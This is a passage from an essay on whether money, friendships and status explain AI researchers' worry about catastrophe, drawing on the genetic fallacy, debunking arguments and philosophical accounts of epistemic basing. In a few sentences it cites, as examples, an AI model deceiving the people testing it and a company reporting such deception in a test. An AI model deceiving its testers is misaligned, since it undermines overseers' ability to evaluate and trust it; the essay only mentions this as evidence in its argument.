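By his account, Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on machine learning. He got the impression that their colleagues ignored the Institute's arguments without concrete reasons, and that some avoided the topic for fear of looking unserious. In early 2014 he began a short investigation, and by June he guessed that useful work was going undone. Then Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book-length version of the argument. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead it got a lot of favourable attention,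 the AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem, and the published criticisms seemed weak to Karnofsky. None of the AI researchers he read used his own argument about tools.

Holden Karnofsky had assumed that there were strong counterarguments to the worry about AI, but reports from a conference on AI safety that the Future of Life Institute held in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced him that there were none. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, a way of training software by trial and error, and now thought that agents might be easier to build than tools. By then he considered the danger real. Later that year Open Philanthropy decided to fund the grant programme that Musk had started. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that his change of mind had been a major factor in the foundation's decision to take up AI risk.

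In this case the belief led to the funding. Karnofsky ran an organisation that would have carried on without AI, and he had publicly told the Institute's supporters that their argument was bad. The bias towards consistency that Ng describes should have kept Karnofsky a sceptic. Musk's gift even gave him a reason to stay away, because he worried that the field was no longer neglected just as he had come to see the case for it. He did not conclude until 2016 that there was still plenty for a foundation to do.

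The documents from 2010 and 2012 show what Karnofsky thought at the time, but his reasons for changing his mind come from his own recollection, written after he had committed his foundation to the cause. He expected readers to ask whether a new social circle had influenced him, and answered that it had, but only as a relatively minor factor. By 2016 he shared a house with Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute and now worked for Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky added that his other housemates were not closely tied to the movement and that he had little social contact with the rest of it. We have only his word for how much his social circle mattered, and Kunda's experiments suggest that people are poor judges of what has influenced them.

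Most of what persuaded him was also evidence about other people's opinions. Asking what the experts think is sensible for someone who does not feel qualified to judge the technical arguments, and his method could have led him to decide against the Institute if the experts had produced a good rebuttal. But it would also make a belief more convincing as it became more fashionable. Someone using it in 2015 would have struggled to separate the quality of Bostrom's book from the prestige of the people who praised it.

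These dates refute the strong version of the charge, that nobody would believe this unless somebody paid them to. Good, Legg and Karnofsky all came to take the danger seriously when doing so brought them no obvious financial gain. The dates do not help to assess the claims that incentives now maintain or inflate the worry. Whether they support any conclusion about people who joined after 2015 is a separate question.

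### Early donors, early status

Even for the years before 2015, it is a little misleading to say that the worry came before the money. The Singularity Institute had donors from the beginning. Yudkowsky was enthusiastic about AI before the Institute opened and came to fear it only afterward.

The early funding was also more comfortable than the totals suggest. In a comment on Karnofsky's critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky admitted that he had not been able to run the organisation, and that the people he had hoped would run it hadn't managed either. He wrote that it survived only because it had enough funding to take risks. Another commenter told one of the Institute's researchers that he had the kind of freedom every researcher dreams of, and asked why donors should pay for his projects in particular. The researcher suggested that some people liked his earlier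 papers and thought he was working on the most important topic in the world.

A few jobs like this could not have attracted many people. But they could have mattered a great deal to the people who held them, and those people wrote much of what later entrants read. The accusation that money shaped the worry is also older than the large grants. In the comments on Legg's LessWrong interview, one reader suggested that the Institute would find it inconvenient if superintelligent machines were likely to keep some humans around, because that would weaken its pitch to donors. Another replied that the Institute had only a handful of researchers, who held diverse views.

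Status and belonging are harder to rule out as motives than pay. Bostrom had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and spent his limited spare time with people who hoped to use technology to extend and improve human life. These friends took the far future seriously and would have found a paper about superintelligent machines interesting instead of absurd. But they were enthusiastic about technology, so he can't have won their approval simply by being alarmed about it.

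The Singularity Institute came closer to rewarding its members for their standing in the group. It ran a programme for visiting fellows and, according to one commenter, gave them internal points for writing conference papers and for their karma on LessWrong, a tally of other users' votes on their posts. Approval could also come from outside. GiveWell (2011) published a transcript of a conversation with Tallinn that quotes Moshe Looks, described there as Google's lead developer of human-level AI, telling AI developers at an Oxford conference that they really should listen to Yudkowsky, even if it was annoying to admit he was right.

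None of this shows that people had to be alarmed to be liked. Karnofsky told the Institute's most devoted supporters not to donate to it, and several of them were delighted. One said he was "blown away" by the critique and that the Institute desperately needed to hire someone like Karnofsky. Muehlhauser, who read a draft, generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the Institute had not yet answered clearly. Groups that punish dissent don't usually respond this way, but Karnofsky was an unusually valuable critic because his recommendations moved donors' money. A student with the same doubts and no influence might have been received less warmly.

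Outside the group, the belief probably did people more harm than good. Karnofsky's friends told him that such arguments sounded crazy in a way that was hard to refute, and some AI researchers avoided the subject to protect their reputations. But a person can lose standing with strangers while gaining it with the people she sees every week, whose approval may matter more to her. The dated documents record what the founders said in public but contain very little about whose approval each of them cared about when they first took up the idea.

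### The people who heard the argument and left

Founders are also an unusual sample of the people who met the argument, because those who found it overwhelming wrote papers and started institutes, while those who found it silly went back to their other work. Suppose 10,000 people read about the danger before 2010. Even if the argument was so weak that it convinced only one reader in a thousand, it would still have produced ten sincere founders whom nobody had paid, and they would have been no less sincere than if it had convinced half the readers. Their sincerity is therefore poor evidence of how good the argument was. To judge that, we would need to know how many readers were unconvinced, and why.

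The comments on GiveWell's 2010 post show some of the split. Beckstead went on to work on existential risk for a living. Another reader, Robert Daoust, had read many of the same LessWrong essays but preferred charities that help people who are alive now, because "risks are only 'risks'". Karnofsky was somewhere in between, but he would have counted as unpersuaded that summer and for about four years after.

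His example weakens the objection a little, since it shows that at least one person who was unconvinced at first changed his mind after looking harder. But we know about him because he changed his mind and then had grants to give. People who looked equally hard and decided that the danger was small had less reason to write a long account of their reasoning. The 2008 survey doesn't help us find them, because it questioned people who had already come to Oxford to discuss global catastrophes, and it left out blank answers.

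## The case that motives are beside the point

Andreessen and Ng ask who gains from the fear of AI, while defenders of the field ask who had the fear before there was anything to gain. Someone who wants to know whether AI will kill us could object to both questions and say that only the arguments matter, because whether superhuman machines escape our control doesn't depend on what anyone earned by predicting it.

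Both sides would then be committing the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim true or false by the origin of the belief when that origin has no bearing on the claim's truth. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study showed that her constituents wouldn't elect her otherwise. It would be fallacious to conclude that her position is wrong. He then supposes that she had other reasons, and that the position made it harder for her to raise money. We might applaud her courage, but it would be just as fallacious to conclude that she is right.

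The same goes for Jacob Coxon, who probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic. His sacrifice is good evidence that he means what he says, but it doesn't make AI any more dangerous.

### Finding a claim and justifying it

Klement thinks the term "genetic fallacy" probably dates from the 1920s or 1930s. It originally described the mistake of confusing a scientific theory's history with its logical structure. Textbooks later extended it to all beliefs, and their definitions still differ. Some count both accepting and rejecting a belief because of its origin, while others count only rejecting it. Under the narrower definition, Andreessen commits the fallacy but the people who answer him with dates do not. However, Klement points out that the usual reason for calling it a fallacy, that origins are irrelevant, applies equally to accepting a belief because of its origin.

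Many philosophers trace the distinction behind the term "genetic fallacy" to a 1938 book by Hans Reichenbach, though Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, finds it implicit in earlier work. Reichenbach separated how a physicist finds a theorem, which he called the context of discovery, from how she presents it to the public with the facts that support it, which he called the context of justification. Psychologists and historians can study how she found the theorem, but only logic can settle whether the facts support it. Ward also mentions the philosopher Ronald Giere's suggestion that the distinction was important in 1938 because, if a scientist's personal characteristics have nothing to do with whether his hypothesis is valid, nobody can dismiss a theory as "Jewish science".

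The cause of a belief can also be a reason for it. Ward borrows the example of a driver who hears a clunking sound and concludes that her car needs servicing. The sound both caused her belief and justifies it. A researcher might become worried after watching an AI model deceive the people testing it. What she saw caused her worry, and she can also offer it to others as a reason to worry. Her salary may be another cause, but she couldn't offer that as a reason.

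### Why a bad origin doesn't make a belief false

Klement calls a way of forming beliefs reliable if it produces true beliefs much more often than false ones. Looking at a cat in daylight from a few feet away is reliable, so someone who concludes this way that the cat is on the mat is probably right.

It is much harder to argue that a belief is false because its source is unreliable. Wishful thinking is unreliable, and so is a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions. But the toy is right about half the time. If we learn that a friend got a belief from it, we can no longer rely on his word for that belief, but we have no new reason to think it false. We would have one if his source were what Klement calls anti-reliable, meaning that it produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. Klement's example is a teenager determined to believe the opposite of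 everything her parents believe, and he thinks such cases are rare.

Even if critics showed that salaries and friendships have distorted every estimate in the field, AI could still be as dangerous as the researchers say. To conclude from this distortion that the danger is small, the critics would need to show that these pressures make people wrong more often than right.

Being right half the time overall doesn't make each of the toy's answers 50% likely to be true. Suppose somebody asks it whether her lottery ticket will win, and it answers yes. The ticket will still almost certainly lose, because a random answer leaves the probability where it was before.

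This may explain why the accusation feels like a refutation to people who already found the danger far-fetched. Suppose a reader gave AI catastrophe a 1% chance, then went up to 20% purely because she trusted the researchers. If she learns that their opinions are worthless, she should go back to 1%. Someone who started at 20% for reasons unrelated to the researchers should stay at 20%. In both cases the accusation only removes the researchers' opinions as evidence, but the first reader may feel that it has shown the danger to be tiny.

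The critics also have a stronger case with numerical estimates than with yes-or-no beliefs, because a biased number can sometimes be corrected. If a bathroom scale always reads three kilos too heavy, its owner can subtract three. We could adjust researchers' estimates the same way if incentives always pushed them up by a known amount. But nobody has measured the amount, and some incentives, such as shares in an AI company, push estimates down.

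### What the worry of experts can show

Klement is most interested in arguments that use a belief's origin to support it. Writing in 2002, he imagines being sure that the 2004 Olympics will be in Athens without remembering how he learned it. He knows he doesn't form such beliefs by guessing, so the best explanation is that he got it from a newspaper or some other reliable source, and he concludes that it is probably true. Klement calls this a self-referential abductive argument. Abduction is reasoning to the best explanation, and the argument is self-referential because it starts from the fact that someone holds a belief and concludes that the belief is true.

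People outside the field often reason about AI in the same way. They say that many experts are worried, so there is probably something to worry about. The full argument is:

1. Many people who have studied AI closely think that catastrophe is a serious possibility.
2. The best explanation is that they have examined the evidence and that it supports this view.
3. So catastrophe probably is a serious possibility.

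This is a sensible way to reason. Few of us can assess the technical work, and we rely on similar arguments about medicine and bridges.

The accusation makes sense as an attack on step 2. Klement says that a critic of such an argument only has to give reason to think the proposed explanation isn't the best one. If somebody argues that Christianity is true because so many people have believed it for so long, a critic can reply that wishful thinking or pressure to conform explains their belief better. Her reply doesn't commit the genetic fallacy, because her opponent brought up the causes of belief first. She hasn't shown that Christianity is false, but she may have taken away one argument for it. In the same way, a critic can say that AI researchers are worried because they benefit from being worried.

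Some invented numbers show how much an argument about motives can achieve. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that the danger is serious, which is odds of 1 to 19. She thinks most researchers in the field would have a 90% chance of sounding worried if the danger were serious, and a 10% chance if it weren't. Hearing that they are worried should then multiply her odds by 90 ÷ 10 = 9, giving 9 to 19, or about 32%. Now a critic convinces her that a field with these donors and these friendships would have a 60% chance of sounding worried even if the danger were slight. The multiplier falls to 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5, and she ends up at about 7%. If the critic convinces her that the researchers would be equally likely to sound worried either way, the multiplier is 1 and she stays at 5%. To take her below 5%, he would have to show that researchers are more likely to sound worried when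 AI is safe than when it is dangerous.

The critic's explanation also has to fit the facts, so the reply about dates is relevant after all. It can't show that the founders were right, just as the politician's lost contributions couldn't show that she was. But it does show that money doesn't explain the worry of people like I. J. Good, who had nothing to gain financially, so that explanation can't be used against step 2 in their case. Other explanations remain possible, such as the wish for a group's approval, or a weak argument that happened to convince a few of its many readers.

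Even if the critic is right about step 2, the researchers' arguments are unaffected. Someone might object to Good's argument for an intelligence explosion on the grounds that each improvement could be harder than the last, so the process would soon fizzle out. Good could reply that the machine making the improvements would also be getting smarter. Both points can be judged without knowing who paid Good's salary.

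### When the reader can't check the judgment

The view that only the arguments matter works best for people who can check them. Yudkowsky (2008), whose own motives critics question, allows exceptions to it in *The Genetic Fallacy*. His example is the chess computer Deep Blue. We can't examine all the lines of play behind a move it recommends, so we trust the move because we understand how the program searches. If we were told the program had a bug, we would be right to trust the move less, even though nothing on the board had changed.

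Yudkowsky contrasts this with the chemist Kekulé, who first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. A dream is a poor source of chemistry, but experiments have since given the ring structure so much support that its source no longer matters. Yudkowsky distinguishes the original cause of a belief from the support it has now. Where the evidence is less clear, he says, we need to pay attention to sources, and to distrust people with untrustworthy motives if they can offer only their own authority. At a reader's suggestion, he calls this the "genetic heuristic". But he says that technical arguments, where they exist, take priority over psychoanalysing the people who make them, and that we should be suspicious of accusations about a belief's origins when we dislike the belief.

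The philosopher Maarten Boudry goes further in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog. The tobacco industry liked to mention that Nazi Germany was the first country to pass a public smoking ban. Boudry agrees that this doesn't matter, because there is overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful. But he thinks a belief's origins are irrelevant only when the evidence for it is that solid. At a séance with a Ouija board, a glass slides between letters and spells out messages, and the people touching it sincerely deny that they are pushing. Scientists have found that they are, with tiny muscle movements they are unaware of. This doesn't strictly rule out spirits, but Boudry sees no reason to take them seriously any longer.

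AI catastrophe falls somewhere between the cases of benzene and the Ouija board. Nobody has observed one, and no experiment could settle its probability the way experiments settled the structure of benzene. But muscle movements explain everything that happens at a séance, while salaries explain much less of the evidence about AI risk. Salaries might explain why a researcher finds a worrying experiment more convincing than a reassuring one, but they can't explain why an AI model behaved as it did in the experiment.

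A commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought Yudkowsky still gave arguments too much credit. The commenter would heavily discount any argument from a group that makes money if it persuades people, however good its evidence looks. He imagines a drug company scientist who sets out to show that a new drug doesn't cause a particular side effect, and who does so honestly. But because everyone was trying to prove the drug safe, nobody looked for other side effects, and one is discovered later. A doctor who examined only the scientist's argument would find nothing wrong with it.

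This is a good objection to the view that only the arguments matter, because someone with an interest in the conclusion may have chosen which arguments get made. But as a general rule it would mean discounting nearly everyone who knows much about AI, including the companies that sell it and the investors who say it is safe. It seems better to check what people with the opposite interest have said. In the commenter's example, that would mean asking a rival drug company, which would have had an incentive to look for other side effects.

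### When a belief has an irrelevant cause

Researchers may also wonder about their own beliefs. Philosophers have studied this problem through a story told by G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later realised that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between sentences that are true because of what their words mean and sentences that are true because of how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, though they knew the same arguments. Cohen was disturbed to think that he believed in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think the distinction sound.

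*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) defines an irrelevant influence as something that has influenced a belief but has no bearing on whether it is true. Almost every belief has such an influence, so having one can't be enough to make a belief irrational. Vavova asks when learning about an irrelevant influence should make people less confident in the belief.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that learning where a belief came from should never make us doubt it. If the philosopher G. A. Cohen has good reasons for a belief he owes to his education, Dworkin would tell him to count that education as luck. This applies the view that only the arguments matter to one's own beliefs. The philosopher Katia Vavova replies that if you learn that a hypnotist made you believe Portland is the capital of Maine, you should obviously start to doubt it, although the hypnosis has nothing to do with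 Maine.

White's *You just believe that because* (2010) plays the problem down in a different way. By Vavova's account, White argued that Cohen should be troubled only because clever, well-informed people at Harvard disagree with him. Vavova answers that if we found out that a dictator had brainwashed everybody into holding a belief, we would have reason to doubt it even though nobody disagreed. Likewise, people at a nonprofit where everyone agrees that AI is extremely dangerous can't take much comfort from that agreement.

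Her main example is an imaginary experiment. Volunteers watch a short video and then read data on whether pets relieve the suffering of chronically ill elderly people. One volunteer finds the evidence overwhelming and buys her grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then email her that half of the videos contained subliminal images that made people read the data in a particular way, and that everyone who saw them found the data compelling. They won't tell her which group she was in.

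The volunteer can't reassure herself by remembering how strong the data looked, because it would have looked strong to her in either group. The experimenter also believes in pet therapy, but she doesn't have this problem. Someone else might conceivably have primed her, but she has no evidence of it, whereas the volunteer knows there is a 50% chance that she was primed. Vavova concludes that people should become less confident to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief in question or on the arguments that led to it.

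White had warned against the more demanding rule that we must have independent reason to think we are reliable before we can trust ourselves. Nobody could meet that standard for all their beliefs at once, so it leads to doubting everything. Vavova's rule avoids this because it applies only when there is positive evidence of a mistake. So a researcher need not revise her estimate just because someone remarks that she would say that, given her job. The remark describes a way she could be wrong, which she presumably knew already.

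But suppose the researcher learns more. People who join her nonprofit without a view say 30% after two years, and people who join the safety team at an AI company without a view say 5%, after reading the same papers. She chose between the two jobs by tossing a coin, and considers them equally good places to learn the truth. She is now in Cohen's position, and by Vavova's rule she can't defend her 30% by going over the papers again. If she thinks it equally likely that the nonprofit has misled her and that the company has misled its staff, and that whoever wasn't misled is right, a rough compromise is

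(0.5 × 30%) + (0.5 × 5%) = 17.5%.

Other facts would change the answer. If people at the nonprofit already said 30% when they arrived, the difference would come from who applies for the job, not from what the job does to them. She could stay closer to 30% if she had independent reason to think the company distorts judgment more, perhaps because its staff would lose a lot of money if governments stopped the work.

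Most researchers know that their friends are worried and that their jobs depend on the danger being real, but they don't know whether this has moved their estimates by twenty points or not at all. *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* (Yarandi 2023) discusses "gray cases", in which learning about an irrelevant factor is a cause for worry but doesn't justify giving up the belief. A researcher in this position could reasonably keep her estimate while trying to find out what it depends on.

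### Weighing an argument or trusting a person

Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, begins by observing that most of our beliefs come from what other people tell us. Someone reading a warning or a reassurance about AI can therefore ask whether they are weighing an argument or trusting a person. One way to tell is to imagine learning that the author had been lying for money all along, and to ask how much reason to believe the claim would remain.

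Andreessen claims that a machine can't want to kill us because it isn't alive. Even if he wrote this purely to protect his investments, his motives wouldn't affect whether something has to be alive to pursue a goal that gets people killed. Motives do matter when Kokotajlo's estimate of about 80% is quoted without his reasoning, because the estimate would be worthless if he were lying. Anyone who moves towards 80% on hearing it is trusting him, and has good reason to ask about his incentives, including the money he risked by refusing to sign OpenAI's promise.

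Most of what people read about AI risk combines claims they can assess themselves with claims they have to take on trust. When a company reports that its model tried to deceive its testers, a reader can judge whether that behaviour would be dangerous in a more capable system. But she has to trust the company to have described the test accurately and not to have left out a hundred others in which the model behaved well.

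## How to tell what a belief now rests on

Anyone who takes a researcher's estimate of the risk on trust has reason to ask what sustains it today. Knowing when she first became worried doesn't settle this, because she may have been persuaded by an argument at first and now depend on her colleagues' approval, or the other way round.

Philosophers use the word *basing* for the relation between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* explains. Ye's *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* gives an example. Anna and Barry have both done exceptionally well in the papers and exams for a course, which is strong evidence that they will get an A. Anna bases her belief that she will get an A on that evidence, while Barry believes he will get one because he hopes it is true. Barry has good reasons for his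 belief, but he doesn't hold it for those reasons.

Critics think many AI researchers are like Barry. These researchers usually respond by laying out their arguments, but Barry could lay out his exam results too. To answer the critics, a researcher has to show that she believes in the danger because of her arguments, which is much harder than showing that the arguments are good.

### Causes that keep a belief in place

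Most philosophers who write about what a belief is based on explain it in terms of causes. According to Paul Moser, a belief rests on a reason if the reason sustains the belief and the person is aware that the reason supports it. The encyclopedia compares a sustaining reason to a rope that now holds up a hanging plant, even if somebody first lifted the plant into place by hand.

Reasons can therefore change while the belief stays the same. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a man believes that Pablo Neruda was a great poet because he believes that Neruda was a revolutionary and that every great poet is one. Later he notices that this doesn't follow, but he never stops believing that Neruda was great, because by then he also believes that Neruda won the Nobel prize in literature and that everyone who wins it is a great poet.

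Some causes of a belief are not reasons for it. Alvin Plantinga imagines seeing Sylvia, getting rattled and spilling hot tea on his leg. Seeing her helps cause his belief that his leg hurts, but the belief rests on the pain. The salary of B, the imaginary researcher who joined a nonprofit in 2019 with no view on AI, could have helped cause his belief in the same indirect way. Perhaps it paid for two years of reading, and the reading persuaded him.

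Kevin McCain proposed a test for such cases. To find out whether something directly causes a belief, we change that one thing, hold fixed everything else that could affect the belief, and see whether the belief changes. Plantinga would still believe that his leg hurt if it had been scalded without his seeing Sylvia, so seeing her is not a direct cause of that belief. McCain adds that the person's reasons must be enough on their own, so that the person would still hold the belief if we took away every other direct cause.

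To test B's belief, we imagine that he has read and understood all the same things, but that his employer and friends would respect him just as much if he doubted the danger. If he would still believe in it, his belief rests on what he learned, and if his belief would fade, his reasons weren't enough to sustain it. Nobody can run this experiment on a real person, but it makes precise what it means to say that incentives keep his belief going.

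Rewards may influence a belief indirectly, by changing how strong the arguments for it look. Flowerree, in *Infection and Directness in the Interventionist Account of the Basing Relation*, questions whether McCain's account can capture features that undermine a belief's justification. This indirect influence could be hard to capture. If we hold fixed how strong the arguments look to B, removing B's salary doesn't change B's belief, even when the salary is why weak arguments look strong to B.

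### The superstitious lawyer

Keith Lehrer tried to show that a belief can rest on a reason that doesn't cause it. *Recent Work On The Basing Relation* (Korcz, 1997) describes his example. A lawyer's client is accused of eight grisly crimes. All the evidence shows that he committed seven of them, and everyone assumes he committed the eighth too. The lawyer has absolute faith in fortune-telling cards, and a reading convinces him that his client is innocent of the eighth crime. He then reexamines the evidence and finds a complicated argument that shows this is true. He understands and accepts the argument, but feelings about the case run so high that it could never have convinced him without the cards. Lehrer thinks the argument can still give the lawyer knowledge that his client is innocent of the eighth crime.

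Alvin Goldman objected that if the lawyer believes solely because of the cards, "it seems intuitively wrong to say that he knows". Robert Audi agreed, because the lawyer would also have believed the cards if they had indicated that the client or the client's spouse was guilty. Korcz replies that these objections depend on the cards being unreliable. If the cards were always right and the lawyer knew it, the argument would add to a belief that was already reasonable.

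In a parallel case, a salary takes the place of the cards. A researcher believes in the danger because her job rewards the belief, and she has also mastered a sound argument that would never have persuaded her by itself. Audi's points apply to her, since she would have been calm if her employer had rewarded calm. A defender could adapt Korcz's reply and say that funders pay only for work on real dangers, so the salary is a reliable guide. But funders learn how serious a danger is partly from the people they pay, so a researcher who took her grant as confirmation could be relying on her own opinion a second time. Goldman's verdict seems right about her. Her argument may still be worth studying, because anyone can check it, but her conviction doesn't make it any stronger.

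Marshall Swain wanted to agree with Lehrer about the lawyer and still explain what a belief rests on by its causes. He proposed that a belief also rests on a reason that would have caused it if the actual cause had been absent. If the cards had not convinced the lawyer but he had believed in his client's innocence anyway, he could not have had the strong desire to blame one man for everything, because that desire would have prevented the belief. Without the desire, the argument would have convinced him, so Swain concludes that his actual belief rests on the argument.

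Swain's account may count one belief as resting on another when it doesn't. In a counterexample by Joseph Tolliver, a physics student measures the length of a pendulum and uses it to calculate how long each swing takes. Her belief about the time rests on her belief about the length. But if she had never measured the length and somehow still held both beliefs, she could have calculated the length from the time. Tolliver argues that Swain's account therefore implies that her belief about the length rests on her belief about the time, which is backwards.

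The same could happen to a researcher who thinks AI is dangerous and concludes that her work matters. If she lost her original reasons for thinking AI dangerous but stayed sure that her work mattered, she might infer that AI must be dangerous. People may well reason like this, but the fact that she could isn't evidence that her belief in the danger now rests on self-importance.

### Forgotten evidence

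Most people can't remember how they learned that tigers are native to Asia, yet they seem justified in believing it. Goldman argued that reasons we have forgotten can still justify our beliefs. Moore (2023), in *Can the Epistemic Basing Relation be a Brain Process?*, borrows another of Goldman's examples, in which Sally reads in the New York Times that broccoli is healthy. Two years later she still believes it but can't remember where she learned it.

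Suppose Sally's sister picked up the same belief from an advertisement for a broccoli farm and has also forgotten where she got it. Neither sister could now defend the belief better than the other. People who think a belief's history affects its justification can say that Sally's belief is better justified than her sister's, while people who look only at the present have to say that the two are equally justified.

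They can still explain why Sally is justified at all. She can reason that she feels sure about broccoli and that such feelings have usually turned out to be right. She has this reason today, although her sister has it too. Some of them also find it hard to accept that anybody could be justified in a belief she no longer has any reason for.

A, the imaginary student who came across the arguments in 2012, may have forgotten most of them by now. Her careful reading still counts in her favour if a belief's history matters, and even if only the present matters, she can rely on her memory of checking the case and being convinced.

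However, forgetting is more of a problem for A than for Sally, because tigers still live in Asia, whereas the evidence about AI has changed a lot since 2012. If one of the arguments assumed a way of building AI that nobody now uses, a researcher who remembered the argument would notice, but A would remember only that it had convinced her.

A belief's history can't be all that matters, because B's reasons for holding a belief can change. He may have first adopted the worry to please his colleagues, then spent five years working through the arguments until he would have kept it wherever he worked. It would be odd to insist that he still believes it to please them. Ye's account of basing allows for this change. It holds that a belief rests on a reason if the reason causes the belief, and does so because the person believes that the reason supports it. The reason doesn't have to be the one the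 person started with. People who think history determines what a belief rests on can agree about B, as long as they count his five years of study as part of the history.

### Where A and B could stand today

The table combines the two possible beginnings with the two kinds of present support.

| | An argument supports the belief now | A reward supports the belief now |
|---|---|---|
| **It began with an argument** | A still knows the case she read in 2012, has kept it up to date, and would believe it without her job | A has forgotten the case, and would drift into having no opinion if her colleagues stopped caring |
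| **It began with a reward** | B first agreed in order to fit in, then studied the arguments, and would now believe them anywhere | B agreed in order to fit in, never looked much further, and would lose interest if he changed jobs |

The rows of the table separate beliefs by how they began, and the columns by what keeps them going now. The founders' early statements are evidence about how their beliefs began. I. J. Good's 1998 note shows that he didn't become worried for money. A similar note written by A in 2012 would place A in the top row, but it wouldn't show which column A belongs in now. The people who give today's estimates could be in any of the four boxes.

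If A had forgotten the arguments, she might be unable to tell whether memory alone or her colleagues' respect preserves her belief. If it is memory, she is like Sally and would go on believing after she left the field, which she wouldn't do if it is her colleagues' respect. In both cases she would feel sure and say that she looked into the question years ago.

### When the argument and the salary would each be enough

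Many real researchers' beliefs probably rest on both arguments and incentives. Suppose researcher A still knows the arguments and would find them convincing without any salary, but her wish to keep her job would also be enough to keep her convinced if the arguments were refuted.

We can't tell what her belief rests on by asking whether she would stop believing if one of the two disappeared. She would keep believing whichever one we removed, so by this test her belief rests on nothing, which can't be right. The encyclopedia compares such cases to a table with a leg at each corner and a fifth in the middle. The table would stand on either the corner legs or the middle leg alone, but all five are supporting it.

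In one variant, A accepts the argument, as the lawyer accepted his, and could fall back on it if she needed to, but only her salary sustains her belief.

*Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy 2017) describes the doxastic account, which Tolliver defended in one version. On this account, a belief rests on whatever the person takes to be a good reason for it. *The problem of the basing relation* (Evans 2013) starts from the observation that "beliefs stand or fall with their bases". It gives a dispositional account, on which a belief rests on a reason if the person is disposed to revise the belief when the reason fails. People don't always show their dispositions, so A can be disposed to give up her belief when the argument fails even if her wish to keep the job would stop her.

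The table shows whether her belief rests on the argument, or on her wish to keep the salary, according to each account.

| Account | The argument, when both are at work | The argument, when it is only in reserve | The wish, when both are at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The obvious test | No | No | No |
| Moser | Yes | No | No |
| McCain | Yes | No | Yes, if a wish can be a reason |
| Swain | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a wish can be a reason |
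| Ye | Yes | No | No |
| Tolliver | Yes | Yes | No |
| Evans | Yes | Hard to say | Yes |

Tolliver's account is the most favorable to the accused researchers, because any sincere researcher thinks her arguments are good. Its weakness is that thinking a reason is good doesn't seem to be enough to make a belief rest on it. The encyclopedia describes a cult member who believes everything his leader tells him. When the leader says that his belief in God is a good reason for all his other beliefs, he accepts this. It would be strange if all those beliefs, including the ones about the weather, now rested on his belief in God.

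Moser and Ye reach their verdict on the wish because nobody thinks that wanting a salary is evidence that AI is dangerous. Ye argues that people can't base a belief on something they consider irrelevant to its truth. A critic who accepts Ye's account therefore shouldn't say that A's belief rests on her pay, but he can still make the maintenance claim, which requires only that her pay keeps the belief going.

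Most of the accounts agree that A's belief rests on the argument when both the argument and her job sustain it, so she may be justified. But other people learn little from her belief, because her job would have kept her worried even if the argument had been bad.

### When the reward works through the argument

Kunda's account of motivated reasoning suggests that the salary and the argument, treated so far as separate supports for a belief, often aren't separate. A person who wants a conclusion still needs a case for it, so the wish works by affecting which facts she remembers and how convincing they seem. Her belief then rests on an argument, but she finds it convincing because of a reward.

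Ye describes a detective who believes that John is guilty because fingerprints and witnesses strongly support it. But the detective's only reason for thinking that this evidence supports John's guilt is a tea-leaf reading. Ye argues that his belief is improperly based, even though the evidence is excellent, because a belief rests properly on a reason only if the person is justified in thinking that the reason supports it. A tea-leaf reading doesn't justify anyone in thinking that.

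A researcher's salary could play the same role as the tea leaves. She cites real experiments and believes in the danger because of them. But if she considers them strong evidence because everyone who matters to her does, and would have found them unconvincing in another job, her belief rests on them improperly. The experiments may still be as strong as she thinks, just as John may still be guilty.

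Ye describes a detective who learns that somebody has drugged his coffee with something that impairs his reasoning. The fingerprints are as incriminating as before, but he can no longer trust his view of what they show. Debunking arguments, which try to undermine a belief by exposing where it came from, can likewise give a researcher reason to doubt her reading of the evidence without changing the evidence itself.

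### When the belief is a number

Most theories of basing treat belief as all or nothing, but the inflation claim concerns an estimate, which can be anywhere between 0% and 100%. Philosophers call the strength of someone's belief a degree of belief, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a field that studies the rules for such degrees.

*Basing for the Bayesian* (Gibbs 2019) adapts Evans's account to degrees of belief. Under the adapted account, a degree of belief rests on a reason if the person is disposed to revise it when the reason fails. For example, two jurors at the same murder trial are equally confident that the defendant is guilty, one because of the evidence and the other because the defendant looks suspicious. If the evidence turned out to be fabricated, only the first juror would become less confident. If the defendant turned out to have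 looked suspicious only because of bad lighting, only the second would.

Suppose a researcher's evidence supports a 10% chance of catastrophe, but she sincerely says 30%. Her friends admire people who are very worried, and without their admiration she would say 10%. Her belief that the danger deserves serious work passes McCain's test, because without the admiration she would still think a 10% chance of catastrophe deserves serious work. Her 30% estimate fails the test, because her reasons alone would leave it at 10%. Theories that treat belief as all-or-nothing would miss this exaggeration.

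Gibbs's account allows for an estimate that rests on both arguments and social approval, but it doesn't measure how much it rests on each. The researcher would lower her 30% estimate if her arguments failed, and also if her friends stopped admiring alarm, so it rests on both. Gibbs adds that an estimate can be closer to or further from what the evidence supports, and that someone who comes close is doing better than someone who is wildly off. On this view, a colleague who says 12% on the same evidence has a better estimate than hers, even if neither is exactly right.

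The size of the exaggeration depends on how we measure it. In percentage points it is 20. In odds, 10% is 1 to 9 and 30% is 3 to 7, so the admiration multiplies her odds by

(3/7) ÷ (1/9) = 27/7 ≈ 3.9.

It has the same effect on her as evidence that is almost four times as likely to turn up if the danger is real as if it isn't.

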